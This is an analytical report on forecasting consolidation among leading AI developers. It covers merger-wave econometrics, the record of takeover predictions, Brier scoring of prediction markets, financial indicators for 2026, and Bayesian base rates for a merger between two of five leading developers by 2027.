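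A government can also get most of what it wants without a merger. It can inspect developers, buy their models, order them to stop training or restrict exports. According to Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives odds of 25–30% to a future in which countries coordinate on AI and check one another's hardware. Such an agreement could leave every developer independent.

A two-year forecast about any one developer needs only a small allowance for government action. A forecast that runs into the 2030s, or that asks whether the whole industry will become one project, needs a separate estimate of the chance of state-led consolidation, and that estimate should not come from the history of merger waves.

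## How well earlier mergers and waves were predicted

Economists usually study merger waves after they happen, when the causes are easier to see. People have also tried to predict when waves will start, which companies buyers will choose and how many firms an industry will end up with. Their record is a good reason for forecasters to stay close to the base rate.

### Whether merger counts follow a pattern

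Shughart and Tollison (1984), in *The Random Character of Merger Activity*, questioned whether merger waves exist. They studied the annual number of American mergers from 1895 to 1979 and could not reject two simple models. In the first, white noise, each year's number varies randomly around an average and doesn't help predict the next year's. In the second, a stable autoregression, part of any gap from the average carries over into the following year.

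Suppose the average is 100 mergers a year, half of any gap from the average carries over to the next year, and one year happens to bring 180. The next three years will bring about 140, 120 and 110 on average. Two or three years in a row that were high by chance would look like a wave, even though nothing about the industry had changed. Shughart and Tollison had few observations for some periods, which weakened their tests, but earlier economists had used the same data to argue that waves exist.

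In 1992 the economist Robert Town tried a switching model, which assumes that the economy is always in either a quiet or a busy state that nobody observes directly. Gärtner and Halbheer improved the method in *Are There Waves in Merger Activity After All?* (2008). In their version, each state has its own average number of mergers, and after a switch the count moves gradually towards the new average. They estimated the model on quarterly data up to 2003.

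| | United States, from 1973 | United Kingdom, from 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers per quarter, quiet state | About 600 | About 120 |
| Mergers per quarter, busy state | About 2,160 | About 345 |
| Waves | One, from late 1995 | 1971–73 and 1986–89 |
| Expected length of a quiet period | 27 years | 15.5 years |
| Expected length of a busy period | No end in sight | 3.2 years |

Gärtner and Halbheer do not find the American wave of the 1980s, which Town found and most histories include. They attribute the difference to Town's method. Town first estimated the averages and switching rates, then dated the waves as if those estimates were exactly right. When Gärtner and Halbheer used the same procedure on data up to 1995, they also found a sharp wave, from late 1984 to late 1986. When they allowed for errors in the estimates, the probability of a busy state stayed near one half for most of the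 period.

Using only the best-fitting set of estimates can give a misleading probability. In an invented example, two sets fit the data almost equally well, but the probability of a wave in 1986 is 95% under one and 15% under the other. The best answer is about 55%, but a researcher who keeps only the slightly better set will report 95%.

Gärtner and Halbheer accept that mergers increased in the 1980s, but they call the increase a "ripple" that ordinary random shocks could have produced. *Waves and persistence in merger and acquisition activity* (2001) offers another explanation that doesn't need separate states. In a long-memory process, the effects of a shock fade so slowly that mergers can stay frequent for many years.

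National totals may also be a poor guide to a single industry. Bianchi and Chiarella's *An Anatomy of Industry Merger Waves* applied a switching model to individual industries and found large differences in how their waves develop and how long they last.

### Dating a wave and forecasting one

Gärtner and Halbheer estimate that the probability of the United States being in the busy state rose from 19% in the second quarter of 1995 to 38% in the third and 92% in the fourth. These estimates use data up to 2003, so they don't show that a forecaster could have detected the change at the end of 1995, before the eight busy years that make its date obvious.

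The model could not have predicted when a wave would start, because it assumes that the chance of switching into or out of a wave does not depend on the number of recent mergers. The chance that a wave starts is about 1.3% in every quiet quarter, or 5% a year. The model is more useful once a wave has begun. With the British estimates, a wave has about a 70% chance of lasting another year.

Few published forecasts of merger totals were later checked, but newer data happen to test two of these models. Golbe and White fitted their sine curves to American data up to 1989, and Gärtner and Halbheer suspected from later counts that the curves no longer fitted well. Gärtner and Halbheer's own estimates implied that the United States would almost never return to the quiet state. Saravia's figure for 2010–2013 is about 10,500 deals a year, or more than 2,600 a quarter, so that forecast held even after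 the financial crisis if the two counts are comparable. However, a busy period that never ends is better described as a permanent increase than as a wave.

For AI, this suggests assigning a low, constant probability to a merger between leading developers until one happens, and a much higher probability to further mergers in the few years after.

### Which companies buyers choose

Shares in a listed company typically jump by 20% or more when somebody bids for it, so investors would pay well for a method of predicting takeover targets. Arnull-Almond's *The Prediction of Australian Takeover Targets* lists early studies, from 1973 to 1984, that reported accuracies of 67.5%, 85% and 90%.

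In 1986 Krishna Palepu, an accounting researcher, showed that such figures were misleading. Tunyi (2021), in *Fifty years of research on takeover target prediction*, summarises the three errors that Palepu found in the earlier work:

1. Researchers estimated their models on equal numbers of targets and other companies without correcting for it, which distorted the estimated probabilities.
2. They chose an arbitrary probability above which they called a company a target.
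3. They also tested the models on equal numbers, although targets are rare in the real market.

The third error is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of targets and correctly clears 80% of other companies. About 5% of American listed companies were acquired in an average year between 1980 and 2011, according to *Predicting Merger Targets and Acquirers from Text* (Routledge, Sacchetto and Smith).

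| | Test sample, half of them targets | Real market, 5% of them targets |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Targets | 500 | 50 |
| Targets flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Other companies flagged by mistake | 100 | 190 |
| Share of flagged companies that are targets | 80% | 17% |

The model is 80% accurate in both columns. In the real market, though, a forecaster who predicted no takeovers would be 95% accurate. In *Modelling takeover likelihood with statistical matching*, a master's thesis on American companies, the best model was 66.81% accurate, but only 1.73% of the companies it flagged were targets.

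Palepu estimated a model on 163 targets and 256 other companies from 1971–1979, correcting for the oversampling of targets. The variables represented six possible reasons for a takeover, including poor management, small size and a low market-to-book ratio. Palepu applied the model to 1,117 companies in 1980. It flagged 625 of them, including 24 of the 30 that became targets. The model's hit rate was 3.8%, compared with 2.7% for companies picked at random. An investor who bought all the flagged companies would have made no unusual profit, because the many false alarms offset the gains on the real targets.

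*Takeover Prediction and Portfolio Performance* (Powell, 2001) tried to reduce false alarms by flagging fewer companies, those with higher predicted probabilities of a takeover. The model flagged 216 British companies for 1996, and seven of them received a bid, according to Tunyi. A portfolio of the flagged companies did significantly worse than normal.

Powell and Yawson, in *Are Corporate Restructuring Events Driven by Common Factors?*, explain some of the false alarms. Using British data for 1992–2002, they found that many of the variables that predict takeovers also predict bankruptcies, sales of divisions and large layoffs. A model of takeovers alone therefore does a poor job of separating companies that will be bought from those that are merely in trouble. The same problem would affect AI forecasts that treat falling revenue or departing researchers as signs of a sale. Giving each possible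 outcome its own probability would help, and it reduced the errors in Powell and Yawson's tests.

The traits that make a company a takeover target also change over time. When two researchers re-estimated Palepu's model on American companies from the 1980s, it explained very little about which ones became targets.

Newer methods do somewhat better. Routledge and colleagues trained a model on the words managers used in annual reports and the usual financial figures. They scored forecasts by pseudo R², which here is the share of a base-rate forecaster's error that the model removes. On 5,647 reports set aside for testing, a model using only the financial figures scored 0.026 and the best model scored 0.034. Phrases such as "net loss" raised the estimated chance of a takeover, as q-theory predicts.

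Buyers were easier to predict than targets, with a pseudo R² of 0.07 for the financial figures alone and 0.10 with the text added. Buyers tended to be large. The same may be true in AI, where Google, Nvidia, Meta and SpaceX were the buyers in nine of the sixteen deals since 2024. It's probably easier to forecast that Nvidia will make another deal than to forecast which start-up it will choose.

*Invest in PTOs or Die Trying* (Odrischinsky and Talja, 2024) used machine-learning models that combine many decision trees to forecast American takeover bids month by month from 2004 to 2023. The best model picked targets more than 3.3 times as often as random selection. If it did as well on yearly forecasts, and 5% of companies received a bid each year, about five in six of its picks would still be wrong. The portfolios earned 0.3–1.0% a month more than expected, but for two of the three models some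 of the extra return came from shares that rose without a bid.

All these researchers learned from hundreds or thousands of past cases. A forecaster has only one past takeover of a leading AI developer to learn from, SpaceX's purchase of xAI, and should be suspicious of any claim that a model does much better than a base rate.

### How many firms remain

Management consultants have made bolder predictions about where industries end up. In 1976 Bruce Henderson, the founder of the Boston Consulting Group, proposed the rule of three and four, which holds that a stable competitive market never has more than three significant competitors, and that the largest has no more than four times the share of the smallest. Henderson called it a hypothesis that nobody could rigorously prove, but thought it matched industries such as cars, soft drinks and aircraft.

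Some later history fits the rule. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, leaving two main makers of large passenger jets. The United States has had three national mobile networks of broadly similar size since T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020. The American car market does not fit. It looked settled in 1976, when General Motors, Ford and Chrysler dominated it, but foreign competitors broke it up, and at least five companies now each sell more than a quarter as many vehicles there as General Motors does.

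When the Boston Consulting Group re-examined the rule in 2012, it found good support in stable industries and much less in fast-changing ones. Limiting the rule to stable markets makes it hard to test, since anyone can say that a market with six strong firms is not stable yet. In AI today, the rule would require a significant competitor to have quarterly revenue of at least $4.25 billion, one-fourth of Anthropic's. Cohere and Mistral are well below that, but the market is far from stable.

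Graeme Deans, Fritz Kroeger and Stefan Zeisel, consultants at A.T. Kearney, argued in *The Consolidation Curve* (2002) that every industry goes through four stages in about 25 years, starting when it forms or is deregulated. At first, newcomers reduce the leaders' share. Mergers then raise it until the three largest firms have 70–90% of the market.

The curve came from 1,345 large mergers over 13 years. This was too short a period to follow any industry through a full 25-year cycle, so its creators had to piece it together from industries at different stages. The timetable has not held up well either. Two companies controlled most of the American local telephone business less than 11 years after the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The three largest carmakers' share of world sales fell from well over a third in 2002 to about 30% now, although the curve does not allow for concentration to fall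 after the first stage.

The first stage resembles AI, where Du estimates that rivals are taking customers from OpenAI. If the rest of the curve applied, and ChatGPT's release in 2022 was the start, the industry would finish consolidating around 2047, which is little help in forecasting 2028.

### Scoring forecasts about AI

Forecasters often use the Brier score to measure how good a set of probabilities was. For N questions it is:

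B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance to a merger that happened and a 30% chance to one that did not. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, so the score is their average, 0.065. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

One small test is Manifold's question on which AI companies would be acquired for more than $1 billion in 2025. The price for Groq was 16% in mid-September and 4% in mid-December, days before Nvidia agreed its $20 billion licence-and-hire deal with the company. The fall was reasonable because less time remained. If the daily chance of a deal had stayed constant since September, the price would have fallen to about 3%.

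Whether the forecast was wrong depends on whether the Groq deal was an acquisition. The Manifold question's rules count "weird non-standard acquisitions", and its creator added that Sam Altman's move to Microsoft in 2023 would have counted if the team had followed and Microsoft had paid over $1 billion. The Groq deal should count by that standard. It would not count under another Manifold question, which excludes deals in which the buyer hires a company's leaders without buying the company.

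Journalists were also divided. Parmy Olson, in a column that Advisor Perspectives republished, thought Nvidia had perhaps acquired Groq "in spirit but not technically". Brown, in *What Nvidia’s Year-End Shocker Says About Next Year*, called the deal an "acqui-hire", a purchase made mainly to hire the staff.

The table shows scores for the prices of the 20 companies on the list under both interpretations, assuming nobody acquired any of the others before the end of the year. The December list had OpenAI instead of Mistral.

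| Forecast | Brier score if the Groq deal counts | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold prices, mid-September | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| Manifold prices, mid-December | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| 0% for every company | 0.050 | 0 |

The December score changes by a factor of about 30 depending on whether one disputed deal counts. Even if it does, the prices were about as good as a forecast that no company would be sold. The September prices implied between two and three acquisitions, so traders overestimated the number of sales, yet they gave Groq at most a roughly average chance of being sold.

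Small probabilities on such sites are often too high. In December the prices for the video company Runway and the database company Pinecone were 5% with about two weeks left, equivalent to a two-in-three chance over a full year. Traders who bet against them could gain only about 5 units of play money for every 95 at risk, so few bothered to correct the prices.

Manifold's question on whether any two of five leading developers will merge by the end of 2027 provides even weaker evidence. Its 9% price reflects a few people's guesses more than the beliefs of a well-informed crowd. At that price, the question had 12 traders and 489 units of play money in total bets. An automated trader had earlier defended a probability of about 25% partly on the grounds that the deadline was "almost four years" away, when it was less than two and a half.

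Markets with more money are not always better informed either. Accrue shows $17.8 million of total trading across 18 questions about which companies will be acquired before 2027, but only about $1,000 on one recent day. The total includes old bets, so it is a poor guide to how quickly prices would respond to news.

Forecasters who predicted no mergers or acquisitions involving the leading AI developers have scored well so far. In November 2025 Manifold listed a 1% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would merge by the end of the year, which earned a Brier score of 0.0001, where 0 is perfect. Accrue's *Anthropic acquired in 2025?* also closed without an acquisition. These scores show little skill, because a 5% forecast would also have scored well, at 0.0025. If the true chance of a merger is 3%, forecasting 9% instead worsens the expected score by only 0.0036. Telling the two forecasts apart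 would take hundreds of similar questions, and the industry doesn't have that many companies.

Some predictions come without probabilities. In *The AI startups founders and VCs say could be acquisition targets*, dated 24 December 2025, Garfinkle (2025) asked investors and founders which companies would make good purchases for a technology giant in 2026, and they named 13. At least one, World Labs, had agreed to a sale by December 2026. The investor who named World Labs put Wayve first on her list, and her own firm had invested in Wayve, a self-driving company. Another investor thought Cursor might stay independent, but SpaceX agreed to buy it within six months.

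A list like this cannot be given a Brier score, and the people on it were suggesting sensible deals more than forecasting actual ones. Their choices still show how hard it is to name a target, since none of them mentioned Poolside, Stainless or Aleph Alpha, which were all part of deals in 2026.

In a column at the start of 2026, Olson predicted more generally that large technology companies would keep using licence-and-hire deals to absorb Western start-ups, and they did so with Dreamer, Contextual AI and Poolside. She also expected them to buy Chinese start-ups outright, following Meta's purchase of Manus, and suggested Moonshot AI and Zhipu as possible targets. But China ordered Meta to undo the Manus purchase, and Moonshot AI and Zhipu were still independent in December.

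## Indicators to track

Forecasters who start with a low probability of a merger between leading AI developers need to know which news should raise it. Ten public indicators cover most of the important factors in theories of merger waves and shakeouts. Forecasters should choose a threshold for each in advance, because almost any deal or fall in share prices looks important on the day it happens.

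The first seven indicators in the table tend to change before companies make deals. The last three change along with the deals, so they help a forecaster recognise a wave but give little warning of one.

| Indicator | What it measures | Theory behind it | Public source | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit conditions | How easily companies can borrow | Capital liquidity | Corporate bond yields; the Federal Reserve's survey of loan officers | Daily; quarterly |
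| Share prices and new listings | Whether investors will buy developers' shares | Misvaluation, q-theory | Stock exchanges, prospectuses | Daily; at each listing |
| Cash use | How long a developer could last without new money | Capital liquidity, shakeouts | Company reports; press reports for OpenAI | Quarterly |
| Computing commitments | Bills that fall due even if sales drop | Industry shocks | Company reports; press reports for OpenAI | Quarterly |
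| Gap between models | Whether followers keep up with the leader | Shakeouts | LM Arena's rankings | Several times a month |
| New entrants' funding | Whether new developers can still start | Shakeouts | Company announcements, venture capital surveys | Quarterly |
| Founders' control | Who can refuse a sale | Differences in valuation between owners and outsiders | Prospectuses, documents for shareholder meetings | Yearly |
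| Licence-and-hire deals | How often large companies absorb small ones this way | Competition for scarce targets | Company announcements | As they happen |
| Regulators' statements | Which deals authorities would allow | Deregulation as a shock | Competition authorities' announcements | As they happen |
| Formal merger talks | Whether named companies are negotiating | Defensive buying | Company filings, press reports | As they happen |

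The readings below are for late 2026.

| Indicator | Reading | Change that should move a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Credit conditions | Large cloud companies are on track to sell over $300 billion of bonds in 2026 | A third of banks, on balance, tighten lending in two surveys running |
| Share prices and new listings | Anthropic's first close was 17% above its offer price | OpenAI withdraws its listing, or a listed developer loses half its value |
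| Cash use | Anthropic has about $264 billion; OpenAI loses about $13.5 billion a quarter | A developer has less than a year of cash left |
| Computing commitments | About 13 years of revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI | Revenue falls for two quarters, or a developer asks suppliers for easier terms |
| Gap between models | Shrank by half between July 2024 and September 2026 | The leader pulls away for a full year |
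| New entrants' funding | Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion | No new developer of general models raises $1 billion for a year |
| Founders' control | Founders, or OpenAI's foundation, can in practice refuse a sale at all five leaders | Founders leave or openly disagree about a sale |
| Licence-and-hire deals | Three in 2026 | Six in a year, or one involving a leading developer |
| Regulators' statements | No authority has undone a licence-and-hire deal | An agency sues over one, or relaxes its merger guidelines |
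| Formal merger talks | None known among the five leaders | Two of the five confirm talks |

The first four indicators depend partly on how confident investors are about AI, so they often change together. If a fall in share prices, a rise in borrowing costs and a failed funding round happen in the same month, a forecaster should treat them as closer to one piece of evidence than three.

### Credit conditions

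In 2017, the Federal Reserve stopped publishing the survey behind Harford's loan spread. The nearest substitutes, neither specific to AI, are the Fed's survey of loan officers and the difference in yield between corporate and government bonds.

Lenders were still financing AI heavily in late 2026. The largest cloud companies were on track to sell more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Even Google, with its profitable older businesses, planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

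The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread. It also thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures. The Bank was warning about how bad a crash could be and did not predict when one would happen. In Harford's terms, credit was still available, which favours purchases of smaller companies.

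S&P Global describes lenders accepting AI chips as collateral, first from specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave and more recently from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Much of what the borrowers owe does not appear on their balance sheets as ordinary debt. If chip rental prices keep falling, the collateral will lose value, and lenders may ask for stricter terms before any national survey records a change.

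Tighter credit can also falsely signal a slowdown in mergers. In August and September 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. More than a third of American banks, on balance, then told the Federal Reserve that they had tightened lending standards for larger companies. But the pharmaceutical industry's merger wave began that October, Exxon agreed to buy Mobil in December, and the boom in deals lasted through 1999. Far fewer banks reported tightening in the next survey, so a forecaster who waited for two bad surveys in a row would not have predicted a slowdown.

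### Share prices and new listings

SpaceX, SK Hynix and Anthropic raised about $195 billion in total from listings in the United States between June and November 2026. SpaceX raised about $75 billion in June, and SK Hynix, a South Korean chipmaker, raised $26.5 billion in July, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Early reports, such as Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), put Anthropic's proceeds at $81.3 billion, from 980 million shares at $83 each. The banks that sold the shares also used their full option to buy another 147 million, which brought the total to the $93.5 billion that Anthropic reported when the sale closed.

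Changes in an offering's terms just before listing are a useful sign of demand. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70–78 each, which would have raised $61 billion at the midpoint. By the time trading began two days later, investors had bought shares worth a third more.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. SpaceX was worth $2.1 trillion after its first day in June and about $1.95 trillion in November. Forecasters should take prices from the exchange, because press reports can be unreliable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a later closing price of $119.68 for Anthropic, but the article is time-stamped about three hours before the market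 closed that day.

The wider market is a poor substitute for a developer's own share price. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed because of worries about AI. Stan also reports that Sam Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. At the time, Altman's company, OpenAI, was having trouble selling its shares at the price it wanted.

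*OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in mid-September investors offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. OpenAI then proposed to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, close to the investors' first offer, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

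OpenAI's plan to list in 2027 is weaker evidence of trouble than headlines about a delay suggest. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A forecaster should react if OpenAI cancels the listing or lists at a valuation well below $1.25 trillion.

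### Cash in hand

Anthropic's operating loss and cash balance are better indicators than its net loss. The net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is almost useless as an indicator because most of it came from the accounting for the company's convertible notes.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an unused credit line, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The listing and private share sale added about $117.6 billion before fees, bringing the total to roughly $264 billion.

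Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% in the third quarter, excluding staff share awards and charitable charges. On revenue of $17 billion, that implies costs of about $14.4 billion. If those costs doubled and revenue did not grow, Anthropic would lose about $12 billion a quarter, and its cash would still last more than five years. The calculation leaves out spending on buildings and equipment, but Anthropic is clearly nowhere near having to sell itself for lack of money.

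OpenAI's operating loss is about $13.5 billion a quarter, nearly 24 times Anthropic's. At that rate, the $20 billion it is seeking would last less than five months, and the $122 billion it raised in March would last about nine quarters, until mid-2028. These figures are rough because operating losses include some non-cash costs and exclude chip purchases. They suggest that OpenAI has enough money to wait until late 2027 to list, but that a failed listing could become a serious problem within a year.

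### Promises to buy computing

Anthropic's commitments are larger than estimates based on its first prospectus suggested. In November it reported about $895.4 billion in commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic spread the payments evenly over 20 years, it would pay about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its current annual revenue, but it will probably owe more in the earlier years.

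As of June, Anthropic's customers had contracted to pay it about $10.8 billion in the future, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has now promised its suppliers about $83 for every dollar of that. Roughly 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can leave with little or no notice.

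Customers have used more so far. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. But the company's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Falling prices would matter most if use also stopped growing, because Anthropic would then be in the same position as the railroads and long-distance carriers.

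An operating loss can come from too much demand as well as too little. Anthropic went from a profit of $974 million to a third-quarter loss of $567 million, mainly because it had reserved too little computing for its customers and had to rent $5 billion of it at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Forecasters should therefore check why a developer lost money before raising their estimate of the chance that it will be sold.

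### Why a successful listing can mean two things

Anthropic's listing made it a stronger buyer. It now has tradable shares to offer and could pay $20 billion, the reported combined value of Cohere and Aleph Alpha, with less than 8% of its cash.

The listing also made Anthropic harder to buy. Anthropic is now worth $1.75 trillion, so even Microsoft, worth $3.8 trillion, would have to give Anthropic's owners nearly a third of the combined company, before any premium. Anthropic also has five years of cash, which gives it little reason to accept an offer.

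After a developer successfully lists on the stock market, a forecaster should therefore raise the estimated chance that it will buy smaller companies and lower the estimated chance that it will lose its independence. A single number for "AI consolidation" would not show these opposite changes.

### Founders' control

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the co-founders hold a majority of Anthropic's votes through a single Class F share. They own the share through a company, and selling new shares cannot dilute it.

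Two events could weaken this defence. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in their company for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree how to cast its votes, those votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Open disagreement among the founders over a bid would therefore matter much more than at an ordinary company.

A buyer would normally still need the board's approval for a merger. The power of Anthropic's trust to elect most of the board does not expire, so forecasters should track the trust's appointments as well as the founders' departures.

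### Followers and newcomers

The gap between models has narrowed, but Raman and colleagues found that developers have lasting strengths in particular categories. Forecasters should therefore track the gap separately in areas such as coding, because a developer could hold its place in the overall ranking while falling behind in the work that businesses pay for.

AI that speeds up a developer's own research may be an early sign of a widening gap. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If one developer's models speed up its research, rivals that cannot do the same may have to withdraw or sell. If all the leaders reach that point within a few months of one another, the gap among them may hardly change.

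The useful figure to track is how much money goes to new companies that train general models, because in Klepper's account new firms stop entering an industry before the number of firms falls. Total investment in AI is a poor guide to new competition. S&P Global counted more than $200 billion of AI funding in 2025, about half of all technology funding, but much of it went to a few large developers. Smaller sums went to young specialists in fields such as law and health care, and companies in the middle had more trouble raising money.

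### Indicators that move with deals

Deals among AI developers include three licence-and-hire deals in 2024, two in 2025 and three in 2026. If they continued at that average rate, chance alone would produce six or more in about one year in nineteen, so six in a year would be a reasonable threshold for suspecting a wave. The forecaster has to count deals by the same rules each year, or better news coverage will look like more deals.

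A rising count of purchases by AI companies can wrongly suggest a wave of consolidation. By February 2026, S&P Global had counted 13 purchases by OpenAI, including a game developer, an investment app and a hardware company that cost about $5 billion. OpenAI was adding products, and none of the purchases S&P Global lists removed a rival developer of general models.

Regulators' statements often follow deals, because officials comment on what companies have just done. Decisions deserve more weight than letters and speeches. According to Stan, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei in October that Anthropic's listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. The listing went ahead a month later. A lawsuit over a licence-and-hire deal would be stronger evidence, because it could close the easiest way to absorb a small developer.

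Formal talks are the strongest signal but usually come last. Listed American companies must report a signed merger agreement within four business days, but they generally do not have to disclose earlier talks. This rule now applies to Anthropic and SpaceX but will not apply to OpenAI until it sells shares to the public, so news of talks at OpenAI will depend more on leaks.

A merger is far from certain even after talks are confirmed. Tesla and SpaceX, for example, failed to agree on a price. Most of the entries listed as talks in the record of AI deals came to nothing, but that is partly because talks that succeed are listed as completed deals. A forecaster should raise the probability sharply when two leading developers confirm that they are negotiating, then allow separately for the chance that they disagree on price or that the founders refuse, and for the months that merger review would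 take.

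## Working out a probability

Will any two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) merge by 31 December 2027? The deadline is about 13 months (1.08 years) away. A forecaster should first estimate the chance that two of them sign an agreement by that date, then the smaller chance that the authorities have also approved it.

### A base rate when nothing has happened

No two of the five have merged since ChatGPT came out four years ago. Dividing zero mergers by four years gives a rate of zero, but a merger is possible, since OpenAI's board asked Anthropic about one in 2023. Bayesian statistics avoids this problem by starting with a prior, a set of weights that the forecaster puts on the possible rates before looking at the record. The forecaster then shifts the weights towards the rates that fit the record best.

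A common choice for events that happen at random times is the Jeffreys prior, which gives a yearly rate of λ a weight of 1/√λ. As *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) explains, the result is the same whether the forecaster estimates the rate of events or the average time between them. After n events in T years, the estimated rate is (n + 0.5)/T. With no mergers in four years, that is 0.5/4 = 0.125 per year, or one merger every eight years.

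Over 13 months this rate gives a 12.7% chance of at least one merger, about one in eight. That is slightly too high, because it treats the rate as known. The formula that allows for uncertainty about the rate is:

P = 1 − (1 + t/T)^−(n + a)

Here t is the time left, and a depends on the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, a is 0.5 and the probability is 1 − 1.27^−0.5 = 11.3%.

*Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) compares the Jeffreys prior with two others that people also regard as neutral. A uniform prior, which gives every rate the same weight, sets a to 1, and a prior of 1/λ sets a to 0. The table shows the chance of a merger by the end of 2027 under each prior, for records with different start dates.

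| Start of the record | Years without a merger | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior | 1/λ prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board approaches Anthropic, November 2023 | 3 | 14% | 27% | 0% |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 4 | 11% | 21% | 0% |
| OpenAI's founding, December 2015 | 11 | 5% | 9% | 0% |

All these answers are based on the fact that no merger has happened. The eleven-year record is the least suitable because Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and xAI in 2023, so most of the possible mergers could not have happened for much of that time.

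Extending the record back to January 2014 adds Google's purchase of the AI laboratory DeepMind, arguably a merger of two leading developers. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, advise forecasters not to count an event they used to choose the starting date, because a record chosen that way always contains at least one event. Their formula for this case gives a probability of 8%.

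Sevilla and Erdil propose a replacement for Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). For events spread over time, that rule's answer depends on what counts as a trial. After four years without a merger, it gives a 17% chance for the next year if each year is a trial and 20% if each month is. Their formula doesn't depend on that choice and, when there have been no events, gives the same answer as a uniform prior. They warn that it overestimates the probability when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, and both conditions hold here.

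Four years without a merger rule out very little. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains that if none of n patients has had a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. The equivalent limit for four years without a merger is 3/4 a year, or three mergers every four years, and the record is also consistent with lower rates.

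| True yearly rate | Chance of no merger in four years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 92% |
| 12.5% | 61% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 75% | 5% |

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) conclude in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that when an event has not yet happened, a forecaster should use existing knowledge to set the prior. In their example, a new X-ray contrast agent has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The surgeons' rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. With a prior centred on the older agent's known risk of 0.15%, the estimated risk is 0.022%. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to the older agent's record is the record of other industries with a few large firms.

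### Rates from other industries

Five companies can form 10 different pairs, and seven can form 21. A merger rate from an industry with seven leaders therefore has to be multiplied by 10/21 before it applies to the five AI developers, assuming every pair is equally likely to merge.

| Period | Mergers among the seven | Yearly rate, Jeffreys prior | Rate for five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby Bells, 1984 to February 1996 | 0 in 12 years | 4% | 2% |
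| Largest railroads, 2001 to 2026 | 1 in 25 years | 6% | 3% |
| Baby Bells, February 1996 to June 2000 | 3 in 4.4 years | 80% | 38% |

The quiet periods suggest a rate of 2–3% a year, far below the 12.5% from the AI record alone. The busy period suggests a rate more than ten times the quiet one. That contrast is probably too strong, because the Telecommunications Act abruptly changed the Bells' business. In the industries Harford studied, bids were 4.4 times as frequent in a wave as at other times. Gärtner and Halbheer's estimates imply ratios of 3.6 for the United States and 2.9 for Britain. With a quiet rate of 2%, these three ratios imply a wave rate of only 6–9%.

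### The two-state model

A single rate hides the difference between quiet times and merger waves. The two-state model uses a rate for each and weights them by the chance of being in a wave:

P = 1 − [(1 − w)e^(−qt) + we^(−rt)]

Here q is the yearly rate in quiet times, r is the yearly rate in a wave, w is the chance that the industry is in a wave, and t is the time left in years.

Bianchi and Chiarella estimated a fuller version on 65,073 American bids from 1983 to 2016, grouped by quarter and into 12 industries. In their model, the chance of moving between states changes with share prices, credit and economic output. They also tried three states, but the two-state model better predicted data that had not been used to estimate it.

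The simple formula assumes the state does not change before the deadline. If a quiet industry has a 5% chance a year of entering a wave, as Gärtner and Halbheer's estimates for the United States suggest, this assumption changes the answer by less than half a percentage point.

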